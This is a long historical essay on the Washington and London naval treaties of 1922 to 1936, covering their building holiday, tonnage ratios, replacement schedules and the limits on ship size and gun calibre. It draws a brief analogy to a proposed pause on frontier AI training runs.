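# Battleship-building holidays and limits on ship size in the interwar naval treaties, and what they suggest about pausing frontier AI training

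## The naval race after 1916 and the treaties that answered it

The largest naval powers limited the number and size of their warships through the interwar naval treaties. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first at Washington on 6 February 1922, and the system lapsed at the end of 1936. Its central rule was a building holiday, an agreed period in which no signatory could begin a new battleship or battlecruiser, apart from a short list of exceptions. The governments also fixed the relative strength of their fleets and capped the size and guns of individual ships.

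Proposals to pause AI development resemble the naval treaties. Developers make a new AI model through a training run, a long computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A moratorium on frontier training runs, which produce models at or near the limit of current ability, would forbid developers to start any new run above an agreed size for an agreed time. Size is usually measured in FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. Existing models would stay in use, much as the naval treaties left most of the newer battleships afloat. Both bans stop new projects that are large, slow and expensive, and that few organisations can undertake. How much further the comparison holds depends on what the naval rules did in practice.

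### What a capital ship was

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser, the two types that carried the heaviest guns at sea. Battleships had the thickest armour, and battlecruisers usually gave up some of it for speed. The negotiators of 1922 needed a definition that lawyers could apply, so they based it on weight and gun size. In the treaty text, which appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the term covered any warship built from then on, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre (bore diameter) above 8 inches.

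Governments ranked their navies by their battleships. President Woodrow Wilson told an audience in Cleveland in January 1916 that the American navy was the fourth strongest in the world, not the second, as some people had claimed. *Building a Navy 'Second to None'* (Beiriger, 2017) describes how the US Senate debated a large naval bill that summer, a few weeks after Jutland, the only major battle between the British and German battle fleets in the First World War. Several battlecruisers had sunk there, and supporters of the bill concluded that the heavily armoured battleship was still the backbone of a fleet. Even Robert LaFollette, who opposed the bill, accepted for the sake of argument that battleships were the test of naval strength.

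By 1921 some people doubted that belief. German submarines had devastated British merchant shipping while the battle fleets fought no decisive action, and Colonel Billy Mitchell of the US Army Air Service insisted that bombs could sink battleships. Roger Dingman, in a history for the U.S. Naval Institute, lists these doubts among the reasons statesmen were willing to discuss limits at all. But nobody had a better measure of naval strength than capital-ship tonnage, and the American delegation at Washington adopted it on the advice of its naval experts.

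In May 1921 Leopold Amery, speaking for the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, told the House of Commons to expect a capital ship to take about three years to build from the signing of the contract (Hansard, 1921). Detailed design came before the contract. Construction formally began with keel laying, when the yard set down the first part of the ship's spine. The holiday would forbid this step.

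Few yards could build ships this large. When the Admiralty ordered four battlecruisers that autumn, it spread them over four firms: John Brown, Swan Hunter, William Beardmore and Fairfield. The Japanese navy assigned its last four planned battleships to two naval arsenals, at Yokosuka and Kure, and two private builders, Mitsubishi and Kawasaki. Docks were another constraint. The largest designs British naval architects drew up after the war, at more than 52,000 tons, would have fitted into only two of the docks available to the Royal Navy. Such ships were therefore hard to hide and slow to finish, which gave a rival government time to order its own in response.

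### Three programmes, 1916 to 1921

The race started in Washington, where President Wilson asked Congress in December 1915 for ten battleships and six battlecruisers within five years. The House of Representatives cut this to a one-year bill for five battlecruisers and no battleships. After the Battle of Jutland, the Senate restored all sixteen ships and shortened the period to three years, and Wilson signed the act on 29 August 1916. It gave the navy about $313 million for the first year, up from $149 million the year before.

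The bill's supporters never agreed on what the fleet was for. Most of the senators who spoke for it wanted the navy to rank second in the world, behind Britain's, and a very few wanted it to rank first. Wilson was no clearer. In St. Louis in February 1916 he called for "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", then told an alarmed senator that the phrase was an indiscretion. The version of the speech that Congress printed had "most adequate" in place of "greatest". Yet in September he told his adviser Edward House that the country should build a bigger navy than Britain's and do as it pleased.

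War then delayed the plan. The United States joined the fighting in April 1917, and Congress gave priority to the destroyers its allies needed to hunt submarines. In December 1918 Wilson announced that he would finish the 1916 ships after all, and asked for a second three-year programme. Beiriger shows that he used the request to press his allies at the Paris peace conference to accept the covenant of the League of Nations. Admiral William Benson, the American chief of naval operations, told the British navy minister in March 1919 that his line of argument would lead to war between their two countries. House settled the matter for the time being in April, when he said that Wilson would consider suspending the second programme and postponing the 1916 ships not yet begun in return for British support on the covenant.

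Japan's plan was older, dating from 1907, when its naval planners began treating the United States as the most likely future opponent. They asked for an "eight-eight fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight large armoured cruisers, a type that soon gave way to the battlecruiser. The target stayed the same, but by 1920 the ships ordered in 1910 were becoming obsolete and the planners no longer counted them towards it. The Japanese parliament, the Diet, authorised three more battleships in 1917 in answer to the American act. In 1920 it reluctantly approved the full plan, for completion by 1927. Wilson's second programme had helped to persuade it, although he had by then let that programme drop. The last four Japanese battleships were to carry 18-inch guns, larger than those of any battleship then afloat.

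Britain joined the race last. It still had the largest navy, but it had finished only one capital ship of wholly new design begun during the war, the *Hood*, and the Admiralty expected to fall behind by the early 1920s. In 1920 it proposed a £75 million programme of four battlecruisers and four battleships, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. The battlecruisers show how closely each navy designed its ships to counter the others'. The Admiralty wanted them to match the speed of the new American battlecruisers, which were to reach about 32 knots, and the resulting design was some 48,000 tons with nine 16-inch guns. The battleships would have had 18-inch guns. After months of delay in the Cabinet, the Admiralty ordered the four battlecruisers in October 1921, a date a minister later confirmed (Hansard, 1923).

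By that November, American yards had completed one of the sixteen ships of 1916 and had fifteen under construction, some of them more than 80 per cent finished. Japan had one new battleship in service, another launched and four capital ships under construction, with material gathered for two more. Britain had signed the contracts for its new ships only a few weeks earlier. If all three countries stopped building, the Americans would lose half-built hulls and the British mostly drawings, so it mattered which government offered to stop first.

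### Hughes names the ships

Under pressure from Congress, President Warren Harding invited the other four powers to an arms conference to be held in Washington in November 1921. Governments had discussed armaments at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, but on that subject they had only passed resolutions saying it deserved study.

The conference opened on 12 November. After a short welcome from Harding, his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, who was to preside, presented a detailed plan to delegates who had expected only another welcome. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), which prints both men's addresses, gives his reasoning. He argued that if work continued on the ships then under construction, other governments would build to match them, which would lead to still more building. Regulating the competition would not work, he said, so the powers had to end it. No government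 could be expected to stop alone, and the sacrifices had to be fair given each navy's existing strength, including its unfinished ships. He proposed that nobody build another capital ship for at least ten years.

He then went through the ships, starting with his own country's. The United States would scrap all fifteen capital ships under construction, on which it had spent more than $330 million, together with its older battleships. Britain would give up the four new battlecruisers and every older capital ship that ranked below the *King George V* class of 1911. Japan would abandon eight ships not yet laid down and scrap ten old ships and seven new ones. The new ones included the *Mutsu*, a battleship already launched and paid for partly with money collected from schoolchildren.

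A week later, The Spectator (1921), a London weekly, put the total at 66 ships, which would leave Britain with 22 capital ships, the United States with 18 and Japan with 10. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) reproduces a passage in which the historian George Herring quotes an admiring journalist, who wrote that in thirty-five minutes Hughes had sunk "more ships than all of the admirals in the world" had in centuries.

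Maurer and Maurer (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* that the surprise gave the Americans the initiative but was not enough by itself. Harding had also made a threat a month earlier, telling a friendly journalist that the United States would enter the race in earnest if the others refused. Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister at the time of the American building programme, and Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, both judged that their countries would lose such a race. The threat was perhaps weaker than it looked from London or Tokyo, since many in Congress wanted to cut naval spending, but neither government chose to test it.

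About ninety days of bargaining followed. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the others received exceptions in compensation. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the two leading powers in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. American negotiators had an advantage in this part of the talks because their code-breakers were reading Tokyo's cables and knew what terms Japan would accept.

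### From Washington to expiry

All the treaties use two kinds of limit. A quantitative limit caps the total tonnage or number of ships that a navy may have. Under the 1922 treaty, for example, the United States could replace its capital ships only up to a total of 525,000 tons. A qualitative limit restricts the characteristics of each ship, such as its size. The same treaty barred any new capital ship over 35,000 tons, which ruled out building even one of the British battlecruisers of 1921. Both figures are in tons of standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship crewed, armed and supplied for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water for its boilers.

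The signatories of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers as well as the size and guns of each ship. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked. President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to close this gap, but it broke up without a treaty when the British and Americans could not agree about cruisers. The failure alarmed few people. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British treasury, dismissed the quarrel as one over "silly little cruisers".

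A third conference opened in London on 21 January 1930, a few months after the American stock-market crash, with heads of government more directly involved. This time Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the five powers extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new totals. The treaty did the most political damage in Japan, where the chief of the naval staff fought the terms and Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's help to get them through. A gunman shot Hamaguchi soon after the treaty's final approval, and he died of the wound months later. Over the next few years the treaty's opponents drove its supporters out of the senior ranks of the Japanese navy.

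The 1922 treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and would continue after that unless a signatory gave two years' notice. In its instructions for preparatory talks in 1934, later published by the State Department, the American government still called the treaty "a milestone in civilization". Japan gave notice that December. At the second London conference a year later, its delegates asked for a common upper limit, which would have allowed Japan a fleet equal to the British and American ones. They walked out on 15 January 1936 when the other two refused. *The Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement", as Dingman notes in his U.S. Naval Institute history, and the *Los Angeles Times* welcomed the coming race.

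Britain, the United States and France signed a further treaty that March. It kept qualitative limits but dropped quantitative ones, because the signatories saw no sense in capping totals without Japan. The Washington treaty and the main limits of the first London treaty expired on 31 December 1936, ending the building holiday.

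## Tonnage ratios, the ten-year building holiday and the replacement tables

Article IV of the 1922 treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships that each navy could eventually own (official British print, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924). The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio was 5:5:3 for the three largest navies, with France and Italy at about 1.67 each.

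These totals are also exact multiples of 35,000 tons, the limit for a single new ship. They equal 15 ships of that size each for the United States and Britain, 9 for Japan, and 5 each for France and Italy. Hughes had first proposed 500,000 tons for the two leaders and 300,000 for Japan, as The Spectator reported at the time. The final totals are 5 per cent higher than those figures, which are not multiples of 35,000.

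### Ceilings and actual fleets

No navy matched its ceiling in 1922. Article IV limited replacement tonnage, the tonnage of new ships built to replace old ones, so the ceilings applied to the fleets that would exist once every ship then afloat had left service. Until then, each navy could keep the ships that the treaty listed by name.

| | Ceiling (tons) | Ships of 35,000 tons | Ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | After agreed substitutions |
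|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 18 | 500,650 | 18 ships, 525,850 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 22 | 580,450 | 20 ships, 558,950 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 10 | 301,320 | no change |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 10 | 221,170 (metric) | no change |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 10 | 182,800 (metric) | no change |

Britain started with almost 80,000 tons more than the United States. Japan had 60 per cent of the American tonnage but only 52 per cent of the British. The last column allows for a few newer ships that the Americans and British could add if they scrapped older ones. Even then Britain would be about 34,000 tons over its ceiling, which the treaty permitted. These comparisons are rough because finished ships kept the tonnage ratings of their own navies, and not all navies measured tonnage the same way.

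The signatories used the same 5:5:3 ratio for aircraft carriers, with 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. France and Italy were allowed 60,000 tons each. The plan that Harding and Hughes put to the conference also had totals in the same proportion for submarines, and for cruisers and destroyers combined, but these were dropped during the negotiations. France disliked the ratio even where it had accepted it. When the five governments deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, the French representative declared that the figures did not express the relative importance of each country's maritime interests and could not be extended to other types of ship.

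### Why Japan accepted 60 per cent

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American and British totals, or 5:5:3.5. With their ceiling at 525,000 tons, Japan's would have been 367,500. That is 52,500 tons more than it got, or one and a half battleships. But Japanese and American naval officers thought the difference might decide whether Japan could fend off the American fleet, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*. The effect on relative strength helps to explain their view, since the lower ratio raised the American fleet's margin over Japan's from 43 to 67 per cent of Japanese tonnage, with both fleets at their ceilings.

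The code-breakers who read Tokyo's cables worked for Herbert Yardley's bureau, nicknamed the Black Chamber, which the State Department and the army jointly funded. According to the U.S. Army, Yardley's staff broke the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. Because the American delegates knew Tokyo's lowest acceptable ratio, they could hold out for 5:5:3 with little fear that the Japanese would leave.

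Yardley may get too much credit for the result. The U.S. Department of Defense history calls the episode one of the most celebrated uses of intelligence in diplomacy, but it also gives reasons to think that 5:5:3 might have emerged anyway. Britain and the United States both wanted that ratio and were in a strong position, and *The New York Times* had guessed Japan's minimum without access to any telegrams. Britain had better code-breakers than the United States but worse access, because the key Japanese instructions travelled to Washington by Pacific and transcontinental cables that Britain could not tap. British code-breakers also had nothing useful on Hughes's plan, which he had kept secret and had no need to cable abroad. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, had to settle his country's policy while waiting to reply.

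Article XIX sets out the freeze on Pacific bases that Japan received in return. In the territories it lists, the United States, Britain and Japan could not build new bases or fortifications, add to existing facilities for repairing and maintaining ships, or strengthen their coast defences. They could still replace worn-out guns and equipment.

Which territories the freeze covered mattered more than how it was worded. The American islands it covered included the Aleutians and, in practice, the Philippines and Guam, but not Hawaii or the islands close to the American mainland, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and the island possessions east of 110 degrees longitude, apart from those of Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain could still build a base there. For Japan, it covered the outlying islands, including the Kuriles,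 the Bonins, the Ryukyus and Formosa (now Taiwan), but not the home islands.

A battle fleet operating near Japan would need docks within reach to repair damage, and the United States had promised not to add any beyond Hawaii. A Japanese fleet near its own yards could therefore be stronger than its 60 per cent ratio suggested. The U.S. Department of Defense history nevertheless considers that Japan would have been vulnerable in a war with the United States. It also concludes that Japan did better on naval matters than the United States or Britain, because it would have fallen much further behind if building had continued. Even so, Japan asked again for a 5:5:3.5 ratio, this time for lighter warships, at Geneva in 1927 and at London in 1930.

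### What each country offered and gave up

The American plan of November 1921 gave a tonnage for almost every ship it proposed to stop building or scrap. The Spectator (1921) printed the American figures, and the British and Japanese figures come from the plan itself.

| | New ships | Older ships | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 |
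| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 |

The total is 1,878,043 tons and 70 ships. Newspapers reported 66 ships, which leaves out four British battlecruisers that were under contract but not yet laid down, although the tonnage total includes them. Neither figure includes the eight Japanese ships on which no work had begun.

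The United States offered to scrap the most tonnage, but nearly three quarters of it was unfinished ships. About 70 per cent of the British share was old ships, some of which Britain had already scrapped. Whether the Americans made the largest sacrifice depends on what a half-built battleship is worth to a navy. The U.S. Department of Defense history says they did, and that the American and British navies privately agreed that the treaty left Britain notably stronger at sea than the United States.

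The bargaining over the *Mutsu* then changed the lists. Hughes's plan would have left each of the three navies with one post-Jutland capital ship. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, names them as the British *Hood*, the American *Maryland* and the Japanese *Nagato*. Japan kept the *Mutsu* as its second and gave up the older *Settsu* in exchange. The United States won the right to finish two more ships of the *Maryland*'s type, which the treaty calls the West Virginia class, and would scrap the *Delaware* and *North Dakota* once they were ready. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each and, once they were complete, would scrap four older ones totaling 91,500 tons.

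The United States still gave up 30 ships, including two unfinished hulls that it could turn into aircraft carriers, but their total tonnage fell to about 820,500. Japan gave up six new ships instead of seven, totalling about 255,000 tons. France and Italy had nothing to scrap straight away.

### How to scrap a battleship

A government could dispose of a ship by sinking it, breaking it up or turning it into a target, though it could keep only one capital ship as a target at a time. Breaking up a ship meant removing or destroying its machinery, boilers and armour, and all its deck, side and bottom plating.

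Scrapping a ship had two stages with separate deadlines. The navy first had to make the ship useless for war by removing the guns, the turrets and the machinery that worked them, along with the range-finders, ammunition, torpedoes and radio. It also had to remove either the engines or both the side armour and the conning tower, the armoured post from which officers steered in battle. For ships that had to be scrapped immediately, the deadline for this stage was February 1924, six months after the treaty came into force. The navies then had until February 1925 to finish scrapping them.

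Ships that left the fleet later, when new ones replaced them, followed a different schedule. The first stage had to begin by the day the new ship was complete and end within six months. Under that rule alone, a government could have kept an old ship for years by delaying its replacement. The negotiators therefore added that if the new ship was late, work on the old one had to start within four years of the new ship's keel laying.

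Some scrapping began before the treaty was in force, as did questions about which countries were doing it. In April 1923 Leopold Amery, by then the minister in charge of the Admiralty, offered the House of Commons a table of the ships each country had scrapped. Hansard's *Naval Armaments Washington Treaty* records that Captain Berkeley, a member of Parliament, at once asked how far countries other than Britain had carried out the terms.

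The Americans met their eighteen-month deadline. Time's *National Affairs* reported that on the last day the Navy Department sent the State Department a list of 24 finished and unfinished capital ships that it had scrapped and sold. The ships had cost $197,418,620 and sold for $2,257,474, a little over one cent on the dollar. In November 1926 the British navy minister, William Bridgeman, told the Commons that Britain had scrapped twenty capital ships under the treaty and turned another into an accommodation vessel (Hansard (1926)). Britain had also scrapped one ship that it could have kept for the same purpose.

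### The holiday clause and its exceptions

Two rules governed when a navy could start a new capital ship. Under the first, a navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion and lay the keel of its successor after seventeen, which allowed three years for building.

The second rule was the building holiday. No signatory could lay down a capital ship, whatever the age of its existing ships, until ten years after 12 November 1921, the day of Hughes's speech. Hughes had originally proposed ten years from the signing of the agreement, so the earlier starting date shortened the holiday by nearly three months. The American plan had also forbidden navies to make parts for a new ship, including hull sections, engines and guns, before authorising the ship. The treaty omits that ban and bases its dates on when a ship's keel is laid.

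There were four exceptions:

- Britain could build its two new ships of 35,000 tons.
- France and Italy could lay down new tonnage in 1927, 1929 and 1931.
- Any country that lost a capital ship by accident could replace it immediately.
- The ban did not apply to replacement tonnage that the treaty's own tables listed.

The last exception is wider than it looks, because the tables list every planned replacement for all five fleets. In practice the tables, not the ten-year clause, fixed the year in which each navy could start building again. Because they give years without months, on a literal reading Britain or the United States could have started a battleship listed for 1931 in January, ten months before the holiday was due to end. The question never had to be settled, because the London treaty barred both countries from starting battleships at any time that year.

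### Twenty years of battleships on one page

Each country had its own table, running from 1922 to 1942. The American one, available on the online library ibiblio, allowed the United States to lay down two ships in 1931, two in 1932, one in 1933, and then one or two a year until the last two of the fifteen in 1939. Each ship was to take three years to build, and the table lists the old ships to be scrapped when each new one was completed. The British schedule followed the same pattern. Japan could lay down one ship a year from 1931 to 1939, nine in all, according to its table on ibiblio.

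If the navies had followed the tables to the end, they would have retired every capital ship of their 1922 fleets by 1942, six years after the earliest date on which the treaty could lapse. The United States and Britain would then have had 15 battleships each and Japan 9, all of 35,000 tons, and the fleets would for the first time have equalled their tonnage ceilings.

The tables override the twenty-year rule where the two conflict, which is often. To keep the yards working at a steady pace, some ships had to serve longer than twenty years and a few would be retired early. The British battlecruiser *Renown* would have served for 24 years. According to the British table on ibiblio, the two ships that Britain could build in the 1920s would have been retired after 17 years, even though they would have been among the newest in the fleet when the replacement programme started.

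The tables for France and Italy are in tons instead of ships. France could lay down 35,000 tons in each of the years 1927, 1929, 1931, 1932 and 1933. Italy's first three instalments were the same, followed by 45,000 tons in 1932 and 25,000 in 1933. Both countries reserved the right to divide their tonnage as they liked, as long as no ship exceeded the individual size limit. Either could have built seven ships of 25,000 tons instead of five of 35,000.

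### London closes 1931 to 1936

As 1931 approached, many politicians did not want to start the replacement programme. The treaty permitted replacement from that year but did not require it, although the U.S. Department of Defense history describes a massive and expensive round of replacement as a requirement. But if one government had held back alone, its rivals' fleets would have become newer than its own. The three largest naval powers settled this part of the London conference with relatively little discussion.

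In Article 1 of the 1930 treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the five countries agreed not to use their rights to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 inclusive. They could still replace ships lost by accident. France and Italy could also still build the 70,000 tons each that they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929.

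According to the tables, the United States and Britain each postponed ten battleships in those six years and Japan postponed six, a total of 26 ships or 910,000 tons. France and Italy postponed 105,000 tons each. Under Article 2, a country kept its right to replace a ship if it waited, and it could keep the old one in the meantime. If the tables had stayed in force, each navy would have reached January 1937 with the right to build six years' worth of postponed ships.

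The same article required another round of scrapping. Britain had to dispose of five ships: the *Benbow*, *Iron Duke*, *Marlborough*, *Emperor of India* and *Tiger*. The United States gave up three: the *Florida*, the *Utah* and either the *Arkansas* or the *Wyoming*. Japan gave up the *Hiyei*. Each country could keep one of its ships for training if it removed much of the armour and some of the guns, and left only enough boilers for 18 knots. Ships not kept for training or as targets had to be scrapped within 24 or 30 months of the treaty taking effect.

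This left 15 American, 15 British and 9 Japanese capital ships in the fighting fleets. The Washington tables would have brought the three navies down to the same numbers by 1936, but 13 of those ships would have been newly completed battleships. On the tonnages listed in 1922, Japan now had almost exactly 60 per cent of the American total. Britain, which had started well ahead of the United States, was now about 26,000 tons behind.

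### A ship completed in 1914

A battleship completed in mid-1914 would reach twenty in 1934, and under the age rule its successor could be laid down from mid-1931. The ten-year holiday moved that date to 12 November 1931, and the London treaty moved it to 1 January 1937, when the old ship would be 22. If the successor took three years to build, the navy would have to keep the old ship until it was 25.

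The tables set a different replacement schedule for almost every navy. Britain was to start two ships in 1931 to replace its four *Iron Duke* class battleships, which were all due to leave the fleet in 1934 at the age of 20. The American *New York* and *Texas*, also of 1914, were to be replaced by two ships that could not be started until 1932. Japan's *Hiyei* was in the same position. The French battleship *France* was due for scrapping in 1932, when the tonnage replacing it was completed. The French table on ibiblio shows that this tonnage could be started in 1929, when the old ship would be only 15.

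The cases differed more after the London treaty. Britain had to remove all four *Iron Dukes* from the fighting fleet with no successors under construction, and Japan had to do the same with the *Hiyei*. France could still use its 1929 allowance whenever it chose. Only the two American ships fit the simple calculation, because the navy could keep them past the age of 20 but could not lay down their replacements before 1937.

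## Caps on displacement and gun calibre, 1922 to 1936

A cap on total tonnage alone would not have ended the race, because a navy could still have used its allowance to build ships that outclassed everyone else's. Britain had built such a ship in 1906, the *Dreadnought*, the first battleship with a main armament entirely of heavy guns. Haze Gray's *World Battleships List* puts it at 18,110 tons and credits it with making older battleships obsolete at once. Rival navies promptly copied it. Lord Strabolgi, a Labour peer who had once dealt with warship design, recalled the episode in a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1937) and compared naval staffs to a woman who insists on a fur coat because a neighbour owns one.

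By 1921 Britain was ordering battlecruisers of 48,000 tons, more than two and a half times the size of the *Dreadnought*. Designers had good reason to build larger still. Even Strabolgi, who favoured smaller ships, conceded that a large ship can devote a greater share of its weight to armour and costs less for the power it provides. If the governments of 1922 had fixed only their fleet totals, each replacement would probably have been bigger than the ship before it, making rivals' battleships obsolete long before the twenty years that the replacement rules assumed.

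The treaty that Harding and Hughes obtained at Washington barred new capital ships over 35,000 tons and capital-ship guns above 16 inches. Both limits were close to what the newest ships already had. The treaty listed the *Nagato* and *Mutsu* at 33,800 tons each and the *Maryland* at 32,600. Only the *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, was over the limit, and Britain could keep it. The gun limit ruled out the 18-inch weapons that Britain and Japan had planned.

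The signatories also closed some obvious ways around the caps. Their shipyards could not build a larger warship for a foreign customer, and in wartime a government could not seize a ship its yards were building for another country. No signatory could sell or give a warship to a foreign navy.

### Leaving out the fuel

A warship's displacement, the weight of water it pushes aside, changes by thousands of tons as it loads and burns fuel, so a limit on displacement has to specify what counts. The treaties used standard displacement, which left out fuel and reserve feed water but included ammunition, food and drinking water. A ton meant 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms.

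The treaty measured a ship's displacement without fuel, although no ship would go to sea in that condition. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) explains that the obvious method was to weigh every ship with the same fraction of its full load, such as half or two thirds. The American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed much more fuel than ships such as Italy's, which were built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, American designers would have less weight left for guns and armour.

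Excluding fuel from the treaty's displacement limit made a large difference for later ships. The American *North Carolina*, completed in 1941, weighed about 8,200 tons more fully loaded than at standard displacement, and could steam some 17,000 nautical miles at 15 knots. For the British *Nelson* of 1927, the difference was about 4,500 tons and the range about 7,000 miles at a similar speed. If the treaty had counted a full load, the American designers would have had to cut some 3,700 tons more than the British. Even under the actual rule, the Americans were at a slight disadvantage, because the larger hull needed to hold the extra oil counted towards the limit.

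Any weight that the definition left out did not count towards the limit, and British designers soon used this. The *Nelson* had compartments along its sides that the crew could flood to absorb the blast of a torpedo. The water weighed 2,870 tons, about 8 per cent of the ship's limit. According to Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson*, the British held that the water did not count because it was not part of the ship's standard load. They tried to hide the device from other navies, but most worked it out for themselves. Flooding the compartments made the ship sit 23 inches deeper and slowed it by about a third of a knot.

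### What the *Nelson* gave up

The *Nelson* and its sister ship *Rodney* were the two new battleships the treaty allowed Britain. Their designers were the first to work under a fixed weight limit, and they had to get as close to it as they could because every unused ton meant less fighting power. They started from the design of the cancelled G3 battlecruisers of 1921. Measured the same way, the new ship had to be about 10,000 tons lighter.

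| | G3 design, 1921 | *Nelson*, 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Main guns | nine 16-inch | nine 16-inch |
| Speed | 32 knots | 23 knots |
| Side armour over the magazines | 14 inches | 14 inches |
| Side armour over the machinery | 12 inches | 13 inches |
| Deck armour over the magazines | 8 inches | 6.75 inches |

The designers kept the guns and most of the armour but cut the speed by nine knots. Speed was the natural thing to cut because the engine power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A hull of a given size needs less than 40 per cent as much power for 23 knots as for 32. Smaller engines also take up less space, so less of the ship needs armour.

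The designers then looked for ways to save weight everywhere else. They made the hull one deck taller, which reduced stresses and let them build it lighter, much as a deep beam can be thinner than a shallow one. They used stronger steel, aluminium fittings and decks of Douglas fir instead of teak. They placed all three gun turrets close together in front of the bridge, so the magazines beneath formed one short block and needed less of the thickest armour.

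Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS Nelson (1925); Warship; Battleship* correctly attributes the ship's reduced speed to the treaty. It also attributes the confinement of armour to vital areas to the treaty, but the G3, designed without a weight limit, already had its turrets forward and its armour concentrated over the magazines and machinery. British designers had adopted this scheme because battles were now fought at longer ranges, where fewer shells would hit. They could therefore leave the ends of the ship unprotected and thicken the armour in the middle.

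Saving weight caused problems. The blast from the main guns damaged the lightly built ship when they fired towards the rear. The turrets, which had to be light and include new safety devices, were unreliable for years. Even after the navy had fixed most of their faults, each gun could usually fire only about one round a minute. Haze Gray calls the two ships poorly constructed, but Naval Gazing considers them substantially more useful in the Second World War than Britain's older battleships with 15-inch guns. The designers had also been too cautious about weight. The *Nelson* came out at about 33,300 tons, some 1,700 tons under its allowance.

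American designers tried the same layout in the 1930s, but Naval Gazing (2019) reports that it was heavier than a conventional arrangement under American design standards. The US Navy required armour along 60 per cent of the waterline, so that a ship would stay afloat and upright even if shells had riddled both ends. The *Nelson* did not meet that standard, and British calculations showed that it would have almost no stability left if everything outside the armour flooded. The British therefore saved part of the weight by accepting a risk that the US Navy would not.

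### More speed from the same weight

The *North Carolina* and its sister *Washington* were the first American battleships designed after the holiday. History of War's *North Carolina class battleships* points out that the cap allowed them only 2,400 tons more than the last American battleships, finished in the early 1920s. But the navy expected heavier guns and better armour.

The *North Carolina* ended up with nine 16-inch guns, as many as the *Nelson*, and was about five knots faster. Its engines produced 121,000 horsepower, compared with 45,000 for the *Nelson*'s. Navy General Board rates American machinery of the period as more efficient than British machinery because it used higher-pressure steam and double-reduction gears. These gears let the turbine spin fast and the propeller turn slowly, which is how each works best. Shipyards were also replacing rivets with welds, which saved weight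 because the steel plates no longer had to overlap.

Better engineering accounts for only part of the five knots. The finished *North Carolina* was about 3,300 tons heavier than the *Nelson* and roughly 1,600 tons over the old treaty limit. Its designers also left out one of the anti-torpedo bulkheads, on the theory that a faster ship could dodge torpedoes. They rejected a second, lower belt of armour, meant to stop shells travelling underwater, because of its weight.

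Engines made up a small share of a battleship's weight, which limited how much better engines could save directly. In a 1935 British study of a 35,000-ton, 26-knot ship with twelve 14-inch guns, the machinery weighed 2,375 tons, under 7 per cent of the total. Needing a shorter hull saved more. Compared with a faster version carrying the same guns, the shorter hull and lighter engines freed enough weight for 13 inches of side armour over the magazines.

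### Fourteen inches, unless Japan refused

By 1935 the limits on total fleet tonnage looked unlikely to survive. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, sent that October, the American ambassador Robert Bingham reported the British view that there was "no prospect whatever" of agreeing on total tonnages. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation to the London conference, later told the Senate that every naval power there except Britain and the United States had rejected a new treaty with the old ratios (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936).

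The remaining option was to limit the size of each ship. Britain wanted smaller battleships, but a January 1936 newspaper report preserved in Papers Past's *Naval Conference* said that American, French and Italian opposition had already doomed the plan. The Americans thought it would be madness to reduce the range and striking power of their fleet just after Japan had walked out. That June, The Spectator's *Why Battleships?* (1936) complained that Italy, Germany and Japan had all offered at some point to accept much smaller ships. But each offer depended on everyone else agreeing, so it committed the country making it to little.

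The argument then narrowed to guns, which Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted limited to 14 inches. His reason, as Davis reported in a telegram of January 1936 (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*), was that Britain could not fit both high speed and 16-inch guns into 35,000 tons. The Americans thought the 16-inch gun suited their needs better, and proposed keeping it as the limit unless all the Washington signatories agreed to 14 inches. The British reversed the wording, making the limit 14 inches unless Japan or another major naval power stayed out, in which case it would return to 16. Chatfield admitted that the result was the same, but thought the British version would put more moral pressure on Tokyo.

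The negotiators adopted the British version, with a final deadline of 1 April 1937. Japan refused in March, and the limit went back to 16 inches. The United States then redesigned the *North Carolina* to carry nine 16-inch guns in three triple turrets instead of twelve 14-inch guns in three quadruple turrets. Britain kept the 14-inch gun for its first new ships. Chatfield had told the Americans more than a year earlier that the design was so far along that changing it would delay the ships.

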